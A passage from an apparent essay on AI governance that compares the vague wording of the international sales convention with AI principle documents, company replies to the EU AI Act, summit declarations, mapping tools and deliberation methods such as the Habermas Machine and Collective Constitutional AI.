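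The German-speaking countries have converged somewhat. German courts no longer apply their domestic demand for immediate notice to international sales, and the argument in the region is now mostly about whether two weeks or a month is normal. A buyer who complains after three weeks could still lose every remedy in Vienna and keep them all in Zurich. There is little sign that the accepted periods have converged across a wider range of countries, and Andersen concludes that the case law has split into regional approaches. The rulings in the table aren't a random sample, so they can't show how large the typical difference is.

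A fixed deadline can also cause disputes, though not about its length. *A Time-Limit Running Wild?* describes an argument over the two-year deadline in Article 39(2). Many countries give buyers less than two years to sue, and courts in several of them have held that the convention overrides those shorter periods.

### The critics

Rosett, an American law professor, urged the United States to study the convention further before ratifying it. In a second article, *The International Sales Convention*, he complained that the delegates had often buried problems or "adopted a verbal formula which hides persistent disagreement". He accepted that 62 governments could hardly have resolved their differences without compromising, but objected that a sentence courts understand differently doesn't help companies set prices and judge risks.

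Rosett's example was Article 79, which excuses a company that can't perform its contract because of something outside its control. Gyula Eörsi, the president of the Vienna conference, admitted that its compromise "does not bridge the gap, only covers it up". But he also thought the gap existed only in theory. If he was right, Article 79 would be a good use of vague wording, because lawyers with different doctrines would still decide cases the same way. Rosett wasn't convinced, and listed inflation among the questions the convention left open. For example, a seller whose costs had doubled might not know whether it still had to deliver at the old price.

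Stephan (1999) argues more generally, in *The Futility of Unification and Harmonization in International Commercial Law*, that expert groups drafting international law are likely to produce either vague norms that hardly constrain national authorities or precise rules that benefit particular interest groups. His examples include the sales convention and treaties on shipping and air transport. If he is right, making a vague text more precise doesn't always improve it, because the precise version may favour whoever had the most influence over it.

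Gillette and Scott are less worried about interest groups in sales law, because a company that buys in one deal is likely to sell in the next and so has reason to want rules that are fair to both sides. But a bank that uses software to screen loan applications will rarely be in the position of a rejected applicant, so Stephan's warning about precise rules probably applies more strongly to AI than to sales.

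Gillette and Scott think the convention's main problem was the drafters' incentives. Most were academics or officials, the working group avoided formal votes, and success meant a text that many governments would adopt. They argue that drafters in that position will write vague standards, even though companies would prefer predictable rules. They expect companies to choose another law instead, which Article 6 allows. Gillette and Scott would rather have countries compete to offer the law that companies want.

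A government can ratify the convention while its exporters routinely exclude it from their contracts, so the number of ratifications doesn't refute this argument. Walt says vague terms can be useful when companies negotiate them in a carefully designed contract. But he thinks most companies wouldn't choose good faith as a default, because they would spend more arguing about it than they saved by not writing a precise rule.

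### The defenders' reply

Felemegas, a defender of the convention, calls its shared text a necessary but insufficient step in *Introduction*, a chapter on interpreting the convention. In his view, success depends on whether courts interpret the articles and fill the gaps in the same way. He suggests that they use scholarly writing, the drafting records and each other's rulings, and avoid the vocabulary of any one legal system.

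Article 7 supports this approach. Judges must consider the convention's international character, so they shouldn't simply assume that a word means what it does in their own country's law. If the convention covers a question without settling it, Article 7(2) requires them to apply its general principles, and to turn to national law only if those don't help. UNCITRAL publishes a digest of rulings on each article, universities run searchable databases, and a council of scholars issues opinions on disputed points.

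Rulings on standard terms are good evidence for the defenders. A German court and several American ones have held that a buyer isn't bound by a seller's standard terms if it didn't know about them and couldn't reasonably have been expected to. Some German judges mentioned good faith, while the American courts that Walt cites did not. They agreed on the result without agreeing on all the reasons, the kind of agreement Sunstein defends. It helped that they could all apply Article 8, a fairly open test under which judges ask how a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have understood the offer.

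The noble month is also partly a success. A scholar proposed it after comparing several countries' practices, and the highest courts in Germany and Switzerland adopted it. But the council of scholars distanced itself from any standard period, and Austrian courts kept to two weeks. No court could overrule them. As Rosett had warned, countries are supposed to follow each other's interpretations, but nobody decides which one to follow when they conflict.

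Avoiding national law can also leave judges with very little guidance. When American bankruptcy law refers to good faith without defining it, judges can borrow a definition from the country's commercial code, which mentions honesty and "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". Walt argues that judges applying the convention can't do this, because they aren't supposed to rely on domestic law, and that other treaties using the phrase don't define it either. Avoiding national law works better for Article 8, which gives judges a test to apply, than for good faith.

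To set the interest rate, most courts have turned to national law. Some arbitrators have instead derived a rate from a general principle that the convention should fully compensate the injured party. The interest a seller receives can therefore still depend on which country's law a court selects, which is the problem a uniform law was supposed to remove.

### Good faith in other treaties and in national law

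Five later UNCITRAL treaties, on subjects such as bank guarantees and shipping, repeat the good faith clause almost word for word. None defines good faith, and in October 2014 none had more than eight member countries. Anyone counting texts would find good faith in six UNCITRAL treaties, but the last five add little evidence about what governments think it means. AI documents have borrowed from each other in much the same way.

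The 2001 Cape Town Convention, which covers loans secured on aircraft and other mobile equipment, follows the same model clause but replaces "good faith" with "predictability". The drafters had seen the vague phrase in use, and the official commentary explains that good faith would create unacceptable uncertainty in such large transactions.

The legal sociologist Gunther Teubner made a different objection to borrowed terms in *Legal Irritants* (1998). A 1993 European directive had brought good faith into British law on unfair consumer contracts, although British law had no general doctrine of good faith. Teubner expected the phrase to act as an irritant and set off unplanned changes, while others debated whether British law would reject or absorb it. His reason was that contract law is closely connected with how a country's economy works. German companies relied heavily on long-term cooperation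 and strong trade associations, much more than British companies did. The same words could therefore change British law without bringing it closer to German law.

Two rulings from outside Europe fit this prediction quite well. In 2000 Colombia's constitutional court linked Article 7(1) to the country's constitution and to the relationship between individuals and the state. The next year a judge on New Zealand's Court of Appeal drew on Article 7(1) to argue that good faith has a place in long-term commercial contracts, such as distribution agreements. These rulings show that courts can develop the same treaty phrase without arriving at a shared meaning. Two examples can't show that such divergence is usual, and each ruling may have improved the law in its own country.

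### Do vague texts acquire a shared meaning?

In 1978 the supporters of good faith predicted that courts would gradually work out what it meant. After more than three decades of rulings, courts have clarified less than those supporters hoped. Vague wording became more definite when an article gave judges a specific question to answer, as Article 8 did for standard terms. But "reasonable time" has come to mean different things in different regions, and good faith still has no agreed test. This mixed result is roughly what we would expect from the conditions for useful vagueness, since the convention has many published rulings but no court with the final say and no easy way to amend the text.

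AI principles have less support than this. The OECD's principles aren't binding, so a rejected loan applicant can't sue a bank for breaking them, and there are no judgments that apply them the way courts have applied Article 39. Without judgments, a database or an official digest would have nothing to collect, and scholars couldn't propose an average based on what courts had done. Judges applying the sales convention must also decide the dispute in front of them even if the text is unclear, while a company that has endorsed "appropriate human oversight" can go years without settling what the phrase means.

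The EU's AI Act is an exception because national courts can refer questions about it to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation binds them all. The sales convention has no such court. The Court's rulings may eventually give the Act's vaguer duties a common meaning within Europe, but they won't settle what the Indian or US government meant by endorsing transparency.

One advantage AI principles have over the sales convention is that they are easier to change. The OECD revised its principles after five years, whereas governments haven't amended the convention's text since 1980. But the OECD had no rulings under the 2019 principles to show which words had caused trouble.

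## What signatories did when principles became specific

Courts have rarely ruled on AI principles, but companies and governments have had to respond to proposed detailed rules on subjects where they had already endorsed general principles. If their earlier agreement was substantive, they should mostly accept similar rules.

A refusal can have other causes, though. A bank that supports human oversight might oppose a rule that a person must read every rejected loan application, because it can't hire enough staff by the deadline or because its foreign competitors wouldn't have to follow the rule. It might also have new directors who never supported the principle. Accepting a rule may mean just as little if the bank already does what the rule requires. We therefore need to know signatories' reasons as well as their answers.

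### Google, Microsoft and the proposed AI Act

Google and Microsoft both announced AI principles in 2018. Three years later, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and both companies sent it detailed comments. *Talking Past Each Other?* (Evers, 2024), a FAccT conference paper, compares what the Commission and the two companies wrote before and after binding law became likely.

Evers read public documents from 2017 to June 2023. The earlier documents included the companies' principles, policy papers, blogs and videos, and the 2019 guidelines from the Commission's expert group. The later ones included the 2021 proposal and the companies' replies to two consultations, on the proposal and on a 2020 policy paper that announced the plan to legislate. Evers asked separately whether the three organisations used the same words and whether they meant the same thing by them. Evers concentrated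 on transparency and fairness, which were central for all three and overlapped less with other EU laws than privacy or safety did.

Before the proposal, the 2019 guidelines, Microsoft's principles and Google's principles had nearly the same headings. The guidelines were the most specific about transparency. They called for developers to document their data and algorithms so that specialists could trace how a system reached a decision, and to explain the business model behind the system. Microsoft wrote that people should be able to "understand the behaviour of AI systems". Google covered transparency under the heading of accountability. Evers found no open conflict at this stage, but the companies' statements were too abstract to show whether they agreed with the guidelines.

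That changed when the Commission proposed to give regulators full access to the data that companies use to train and test high-risk systems and, where necessary, to the source code. Both companies objected, citing security, data protection, trade secrets and technical obstacles. Google argued that companies might have to keep personal data that they would otherwise delete under EU privacy law, and that criminals could exploit the channels for transferring it.

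On fairness, the proposal required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Google replied that this demanded "a level of perfection that is not technically feasible". Microsoft pointed out that people make mistakes when they report facts about themselves, and that nobody can find them all. It preferred a rule that a high-risk system should provide "a similar quality of service for relevant demographic groups", with the company deciding how to achieve this.

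The three did agree on one fairly definite point, that riskier systems should face heavier duties. This would rule out treating a spam filter like a program that diagnoses cancer. Evers suggests the companies may have taken the idea from the Commission's 2020 paper. But the Commission wanted a single law covering all industries, with instructions on how to manage data, while the companies wanted separate rules for each industry and targets they could meet in their own way.

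Evers concludes that the prospect of binding law pushed the companies to reveal their "genuine policy preferences". The replies revealed more than the principles did, but they may not have been entirely frank, since a company that expects to bargain may ask for more than it wants. Evers also acknowledges that two companies are a small sample, that one person chose and interpreted the passages, and that the study can't separate the proposal's effect from the effects of other changes in those years.

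The Commission's position seems to have changed too. The 2019 guidelines traced unfairness to human bias, poor governance and price-fixing, whereas the proposal dealt mainly with flawed data. Evers treats the guidelines as the Commission's view, but an expert group wrote them, so part of this change may be because the two documents had different authors.

### Separating values from cost and feasibility

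The argument over error-free data was mostly about whether engineers could produce it. Nobody defended training a medical system on wrong records. The adopted AI Act requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. That qualification would not have met the companies' objection if they had rejected the aim of representative, accurate data.

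The qualification is also vague, and much of the work of specifying it falls to the organisations that write European technical standards, because regulators must presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows the relevant official standard. Evers expected the conflict to continue over these standards and over the assessments that high-risk systems must pass, since companies will want versions that reduce their burden. For example, a standard might limit how many patients' ages can be missing from a hospital's data before the hospital has to collect more. Engineers could set that limit without discussing fairness, even though it may determine whether the system works for elderly patients.

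The dispute over access involved values as well as money. Google's privacy argument raised a conflict between two principles that all three organisations had endorsed but the lists hadn't ranked. The argument about trade secrets was closer to plain self-interest. Evers notes that someone could see the privacy argument as a pretext, but even a company with selfish motives can be right that copying medical records to a regulator creates a risk.

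In the end, legislators kept regulators' access to the data but added a condition on access to source code. A regulator investigating a hiring program, for example, can demand the code only after exhausting tests and audits based on the company's data and documents, or finding them insufficient. This is a compromise about when transparency outweighs secrecy, and nobody could have derived it from the word "transparency" alone.

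Microsoft's proposal for a "similar quality of service" comes closest to disputing what fairness means. But the bank in the earlier example could pass or fail this test depending on which percentages a regulator compared, and a rule on complete data wouldn't change that. Microsoft and the Commission disagreed about how to regulate fairness, but neither specified which measure of it a company should use.

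### The Paris and New Delhi summits

Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. The American government warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. A count of refusals would group the two countries together, although their objections were almost opposite.

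The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 won much wider support. Dawn reports that 86 countries signed it, including the United States and China, while *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gives a total of 88 countries and international organisations. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI whose benefits are "shared by humanity". They also favoured retraining workers and developing AI systems that use less energy, but they made no concrete commitment to regulate.

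The day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government then signed without contradicting him, because the declaration didn't oblige it to accept any global governance.

The wording had changed in ways that suited the Americans. The Paris statement listed stronger cooperation on international governance among its priorities and mentioned avoiding market concentration. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies "that enable innovation". Nolan adds that the governments avoided addressing the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few countries and companies.

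Donald Trump was president both when the United States refused to sign in Paris and when it signed in New Delhi, so a change of government can't explain the reversal. The change of government probably helps explain the refusal in Paris, since the previous administration had signed the Bletchley declaration and Trump had taken office only weeks before the Paris summit. The Americans also had reasons to please their hosts in New Delhi. They signed a separate AI declaration with India during the summit, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. The softer wording may have made signing easy without being the main reason for it.

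Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature showed that the declaration suited the AI industry and wouldn't meaningfully protect the public. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control, which delegates had discussed in the corridors. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, said the commitments were "not completely inconsequential".

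AI companies made two more specific promises at the same summit. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. A company that published nothing would clearly break the first promise. So companies did agree to somewhat specific commitments, but they had little reason to resist these, since a chatbot that works well in more languages will attract more customers.

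### A UN resolution adopted without a vote

Governments differed widely on AI regulation in their speeches at the United Nations in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from outside the Western AI powers and China. Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI. Argentina's president promised "to not regulate preemptively" and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. Nigeria's vice-president rejected "paranoia" about the technology. Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that slowing down must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

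About two weeks later, on 6 October, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote. In *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI, the legal scholar Yuval Shany describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. It supports "meaningful human oversight", explanations, and effective remedies for people whose rights AI has harmed. It also encourages states and companies to assess how AI systems affect human rights.

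The resolution gives each government considerable discretion. It calls on states to take "appropriate measures" against harm and to allow for different national circumstances and capacities. A country could claim to follow it by licensing every high-risk system or by leaving victims to sue under existing law.

Adopting a text without a vote means that no member insisted on one. A government with doubts may stay quiet because the text isn't binding and a public fight would lose it goodwill. When the UN voted on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, the result showed that ten states hadn't voted in favour. The 2026 resolution has no equivalent record of doubts.

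Still, the speeches don't prove that the resolution conceals a disagreement about human rights. Only 47 states sit on the Council, so the speakers and the members were not the same group. A government can also oppose a new treaty but agree with its supporters about which conduct is wrong. The presidents of Türkiye and Argentina might both condemn a hiring program that rejected people because of their religion, yet disagree about whether a convention is needed to stop it. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

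A more specific appeal that September attracted fewer governments. In it, Finland and Norway called for testing AI models before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards, and work on a possible international institution. Norway's government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch, compared with the 86 countries that signed in New Delhi. We would expect this gap if more detail reduces support, but an appeal on its first day isn't equivalent to the declaration of a five-day summit, and more leaders may join.

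### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI. King Charles had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The foundation then developed the text in confidential talks with participants, according to Constantin (2026) in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*.

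It isn't clear what the companies accepted. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reports that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to the principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists people from those three companies and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon among the contributors, but names no signatories. George Osborne of OpenAI said the company welcomed the principles, which is not quite a promise to follow them.

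One principle, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense," would presumably forbid a company from releasing its most advanced model without any testing. But suppose one company spends six months checking a model for dangerous abilities, and another spends a week because a competitor is about to release something similar. Both can call themselves prudent, and nobody has the job of deciding between them.

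"Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate" is more useful because the document includes practical implications under each heading. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which relays a Politico report, people should be able to appeal to a human about the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice, education and security. A court that let software set sentences and heard no appeals would plainly violate this. A hospital that let software assign its last intensive care bed could comply by offering an appeal afterwards, but that might be too late for the patient. A bank could argue that a loan isn't among the most consequential decisions.

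Other parts of the document forbid very little. "AI is an essential engine of human progress" is a claim about technology, so a company can't break it. The document also warns that data centres built without involving local communities may prove unsustainable, but a developer could accept this prediction and build anyway.

The King said that the participants had disagreed during the discussions. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell what the disagreement was about or which words the participants chose to get past it. Scholars could trace the dispute over "good faith" in the sales convention because the delegates' proposals and objections were on record. Confidentiality may have helped company executives speak frankly, but a regulator who wants to know what "prudence" meant to the drafters has no record of the talks to consult.

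Some people who praised the principles were already drawing different lessons from them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind liked that the initiative "looks beyond regulation", according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Russell also welcomed them but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, thought engineers now had to specify who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning.

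Osborne's own remarks went further than the headline principles. He said that companies like his must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, this would require OpenAI to hold back a model until its safety tests were finished, even if a rival was about to overtake the company. An outsider could check whether OpenAI complied, at least if it published its test schedule.

The principles are too new for anyone to have kept or broken them. A better test may come in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at that year's summit. The companies will then have to say which detailed rules they accept.

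### Four open letters

Four open letters published between July and October 2026 were more specific about who should act. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares them. Pielemeier wrote it for the Global Network Initiative, which he directs and which helped lead the project behind one of the letters, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*.

| Letter | Signatories | What they wanted |
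|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | 1,386 employees of leading AI companies | The US government to help "buy time" to address risks and strengthen oversight |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September) | More than 200 academics, evaluators and people from civil society | Standard, enforceable conditions for credible outside evaluation |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) | 141 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments | Independent evaluation with results that countries can compare |
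| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* (October) | 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mostly from outside the West | Inclusive oversight that puts human rights first |

Pielemeier found that all four letters responded to the speed of AI development and supported independent oversight, and that three called for shared standards. He also reported that different groups organised the letters at about the same time without coordinating. Their overlap is therefore better evidence of a shared concern than overlap between principle documents whose authors had copied from each other.

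"Independent oversight" is still a broad heading. It covers both an evaluator who works inside a company testing its models and a government that helps to slow the whole industry down, and someone could support either and oppose the other. Pielemeier sees the letters' different priorities, and the small number of people who signed more than one, as signs of poor coordination. But the overlap may be small only because the organisers asked different people.

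The signatories of the letters *Minimum Conditions* and *Trust Needs Evidence* also want companies to let outside evaluators examine their models. The headline Dumfries principles leave that choice open. A company that refused could still claim to be prudent, transparent and accountable in the sense of those principles, because the Ditchley Foundation says that they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

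*Pacing the Frontier* is the most awkward letter for the companies, because their own employees signed it. Those employees evidently didn't trust their employers to ensure prudence at the frontier. Employees and executives may still share the same values. The letter blames competition between companies and countries for hindering safety work, and an executive who agreed with every word might still refuse to slow down alone. A company in that position would reject a strict rule for itself but accept the same rule if it also bound its competitors, so its current conduct doesn't reliably show what it would agree to later.

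## Ways to merge documents and keep the disagreements on record

People who merge AI principle documents could keep much of what they now remove if they published something longer and less tidy than a list.

### Stating the tensions

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, proposed that the field focus less on lists of principles and more on the tensions that arise when people apply them. By a tension they mean any conflict between important values or goals where people apparently have to give up one to get the other. They picked out four as especially important:

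- using data to improve services, or respecting people's privacy and autonomy
- making predictions more accurate, or treating people fairly and equally
- personalising what people see online, or strengthening solidarity and citizenship
- automating tasks to make life convenient, or protecting self-actualisation and dignity

One of their examples is the House of Lords committee's statement that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. But some software diagnoses illnesses more accurately than doctors and can't fully explain its diagnoses. Read literally, the committee's rule forbids this software however many lives it saves, which its members may not have intended. A hospital can endorse a merged list that includes both beneficence and explicability without noticing that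 the two can conflict. If the list stated the conflict, the hospital would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

Some of these conflicts are strict trade-offs, where somebody has to choose between the two values. Others exist only because of the limits of current technology, and researchers may find ways to get more of both values, for example by building accurate models that people can also interpret. Until then, the hospital must either use the software it has or wait, which has drawbacks for patients.

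Whittlestone and colleagues also count conflicting meanings of the same word, such as "fairness", as a tension. This is useful because a ranking of principles would miss these disagreements.

The approach has drawbacks. Eleven principles make 55 possible pairs, not counting conflicts within a single principle, and Whittlestone and colleagues accept that a complete list is unlikely. The four tensions they identify are also nearly as general as the principles they criticise. A probation officer who uses software to predict reoffending can learn from the second tension what the problem is, but not which side each organisation favours. Real cases are more informative. For instance, when Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital, the aim of diagnosing acute kidney injury earlier conflicted with protecting patients' data. A reviewer could ask each issuer how it would have decided that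 case.

### Comparison tables

Another method is to leave the documents separate and match their clauses in a table, often called a crosswalk. In 2023 Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one that matches NIST's framework for managing AI risks with AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk*, the table is meant to show how a company that adopts one framework can use it to meet the other's criteria.

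The simplest tables only record that two clauses are related. In the table from NIST (2023), a clause on having transparent and effective risk policies corresponds to items under nine Singaporean headings, including three items on fairness. A company can't tell from this whether carrying out those three items would satisfy all of NIST's clause, part of it, or hardly any. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the agency's list of such tables, states that a listing doesn't imply that either text fully covers the other.

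In Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, NIST's own guidance on cybersecurity and privacy texts, the answer is to label each match. Applied to some invented rules for a bank, the labels would work like this:

| First text | Second text | How the first relates to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants that software refused them | Tell them that, and give the reasons | Subset |
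| A person approves every refusal | A person approves refusals of large loans | Superset |
| Give reasons and publish error rates | Give reasons and allow an appeal | Intersects |
| Disclose any use of AI | Conceal any use of AI | Contrary |
| Keep records for five years | Train staff every year | No relationship |

"Contrary" belongs to a different set of labels from the other four relationships in the table. The set that includes "subset" and "superset" has no label for a contradiction, so someone who uses only that set might record one as "intersects" or "no relationship". A comparison of ethics documents therefore needs "contrary" as well.

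Scarfone and colleagues also ask mappers to state whether they compared the wording, the meaning, or the results of carrying out the two clauses. In their example, two NIST frameworks have nearly the same sentence about managing identities, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The clauses only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if the two documents use those words in the same sense. Comparing results would come closest to testing whether AI principles agree in substance, but nobody can do it for a clause that requires only "appropriate" oversight.

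### Mapping tools in 2026

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a catalogue of 247 security and governance controls for AI. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports how well five other frameworks cover them:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 (cloud AI criteria) | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (management standard) | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
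| AIUC-1 (standard for AI agents) | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI risk frameworks | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

The three middle columns are much more informative than a statement that all five frameworks support security. The ratings in the last column bring back some of the problems of merging. AIUC-1 has more full gaps than the AI Act but a better rating, because it deliberately leaves 97 of its 104 gaps to other standards. But NIST gets the lowest rating, even though Bregkou says its gaps are also by design. A reader who saw only the ratings could not tell what they measure.

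A gap also doesn't mean that the two documents disagree. The AI Act doesn't tell companies how to secure a data centre, but that doesn't mean European legislators oppose securing one. The counts show which of the alliance's controls are missing from the Act, but not which of the Act's requirements are missing from the controls, so a company that implemented all 247 controls could still break the Act.

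Written reasons make such labels easier to check. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025), an earlier draft for public comment, compared each control with specific articles, recitals and annexes of the Act and gave reasons for each result. A lawyer who thinks a "partial" should be a "none" can then identify exactly where the reasoning went wrong.

Percentages need similar care. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the EU's rules with the questions in the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers. OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that EU requirements covered 80% of the questions, and that 58% of the covered questions had strong or partial alignment. That is about 46% of all the questions, and the figure still combines strong and partial alignment.

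Other tools help people find documents rather than compare what they require. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses language models to sort more than 1,000 documents by the risks, sectors and stages of development they cover. Most of the documents are American, and the team is still validating the classification. Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a toolkit published with Microsoft, arranges documents by subject and by how abstract they are, with declarations at the top and technical standards at the bottom. Users can see when a subject has many laws but few standards, and which documents build on others. Either tool could place two laws with opposite rules on transparency side by side.

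In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) come closer to recording disagreement. They compared recent statements on regulation by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, kept each company's position separate, and published the supporting comparison as a spreadsheet that they plan to update. Under the heading "A variety of proposals without clear rules", they describe companies that all call for governance. A merged list might have shown only that all five support regulation.

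### The Habermas Machine

Whittlestone and colleagues think that resolving trade-offs takes extensive public engagement, which can be slow. In the early 2000s, Americans argued over how to allocate donated kidneys. The system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people, to urgent cases and to different demographic groups. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula with ten variables won wide praise from doctors and patient groups. It took 20 years, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

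Tessler and others had already built software to speed up this kind of discussion. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who emphasised communication as a way to reach mutual understanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people, whom they recruited in the UK. A round took about 15 minutes:

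1. Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the software used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The members ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
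5. The software drafted revised statements, the members ranked those, and they finally chose between the first winner and the revised one.

More than 56% of participants preferred the software's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated the software's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Revised statements received more approval than first drafts, and groups were less divided afterwards.

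Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. Perhaps people who disliked the first statements had more to criticise.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the voting rule will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Suppose six people slightly prefer statement A to statement B, and four find A unacceptable but could accept B. The rule picks A. The paper proposes guarantees of minority influence that would let groups like these four avoid the statements they most dislike. That seems a better test of common ground, though a statement nobody strongly dislikes may not commit anyone to much.

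*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that software built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because he didn't think people should structure discussion around reaching consensus. Pol.is, an online tool where people vote on each other's statements, instead groups people by how they voted and, in the words of *Habermolt* (2026), can "surface the geometry of disagreement". A drafting committee could use it to find out that its members form two camps over human oversight, but the votes alone wouldn't explain why.

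The main limitation of the Habermas Machine for AI principles is that it measures whether people like a statement, not whether they agree on what it requires. A committee could use it to produce a sentence about human oversight that every member endorsed, and still not know whether a person must check a loan refusal before the bank sends it. The members' written opinions and criticisms might be more useful than the final sentence. If the committee published them, a regulator could look up what each member wanted the sentence to mean.

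### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used public votes to write rules for a language model. Anthropic already trained its models on a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe how they replaced the company's list with one from about 1,000 Americans.

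Participants proposed rules for how AI should behave and voted on them. The team selected statements according to the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. But it also notes that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern. If 60% of participants voted down a rule that the other 40% wanted, the finished constitution would not show the disagreement. Grouping statements by hand can also lose detail, as it does when reviewers merge principle documents. Anthropic did publish the full public constitution and a comparison with its own, so outsiders can at least see where those two differ.

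Researchers who train a model on a principle can test it on hard cases, an option a committee lacks. But *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution. A good overall score doesn't show whether the model follows each one. The paper also describes earlier work by Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model relatively harmless, while specific ones were better for steering finer details of its behaviour.

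### Rewriting the entry on fairness

A reviewer could combine these methods and replace the heading "fairness" with a short record. The record needs a case on which the readings of "fairness" differ. Suppose a bank trains its lending software on records that lack many older customers' incomes, but tests show that the software works equally well for older and younger applicants. Suppose also that the bank offers these loans only in rich cities.

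| Reading of fairness | Who holds it | Likely verdict on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Training data should be representative, complete and free of errors | European Commission, in its 2021 proposal | Fails, because the records are incomplete |
| The system should serve relevant demographic groups about equally well, by whatever method the company chooses | Microsoft, in its reply to the proposal | Passes |
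| AI should reduce disparities between regions, as well as discrimination | The Chinese committee on AI governance | Falls short, because poor regions gain nothing |

Below the table, the reviewer would add three notes:

- **Common ground:** All three would presumably condemn a bank that refused everyone from one ethnic group.
- **Still open:** None of them specifies which error rates a bank should equalise, although it usually can't equalise them all.
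- **Who decides:** In the EU, the Court of Justice has the final word on what the AI Act requires. Nobody can choose between the European and Chinese readings for both places.

The verdicts are inferences from what each body wrote, so the reviewer should let all three bodies correct them. Microsoft might reply that people in poor regions are a relevant group too. The Chinese committee stated ideals to work towards, and might be satisfied if the bank planned to expand. The first verdict may also be out of date, because the adopted AI Act has softer wording, and a bank that could not obtain the missing incomes might pass under it.

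### Length, hardened positions and signatures

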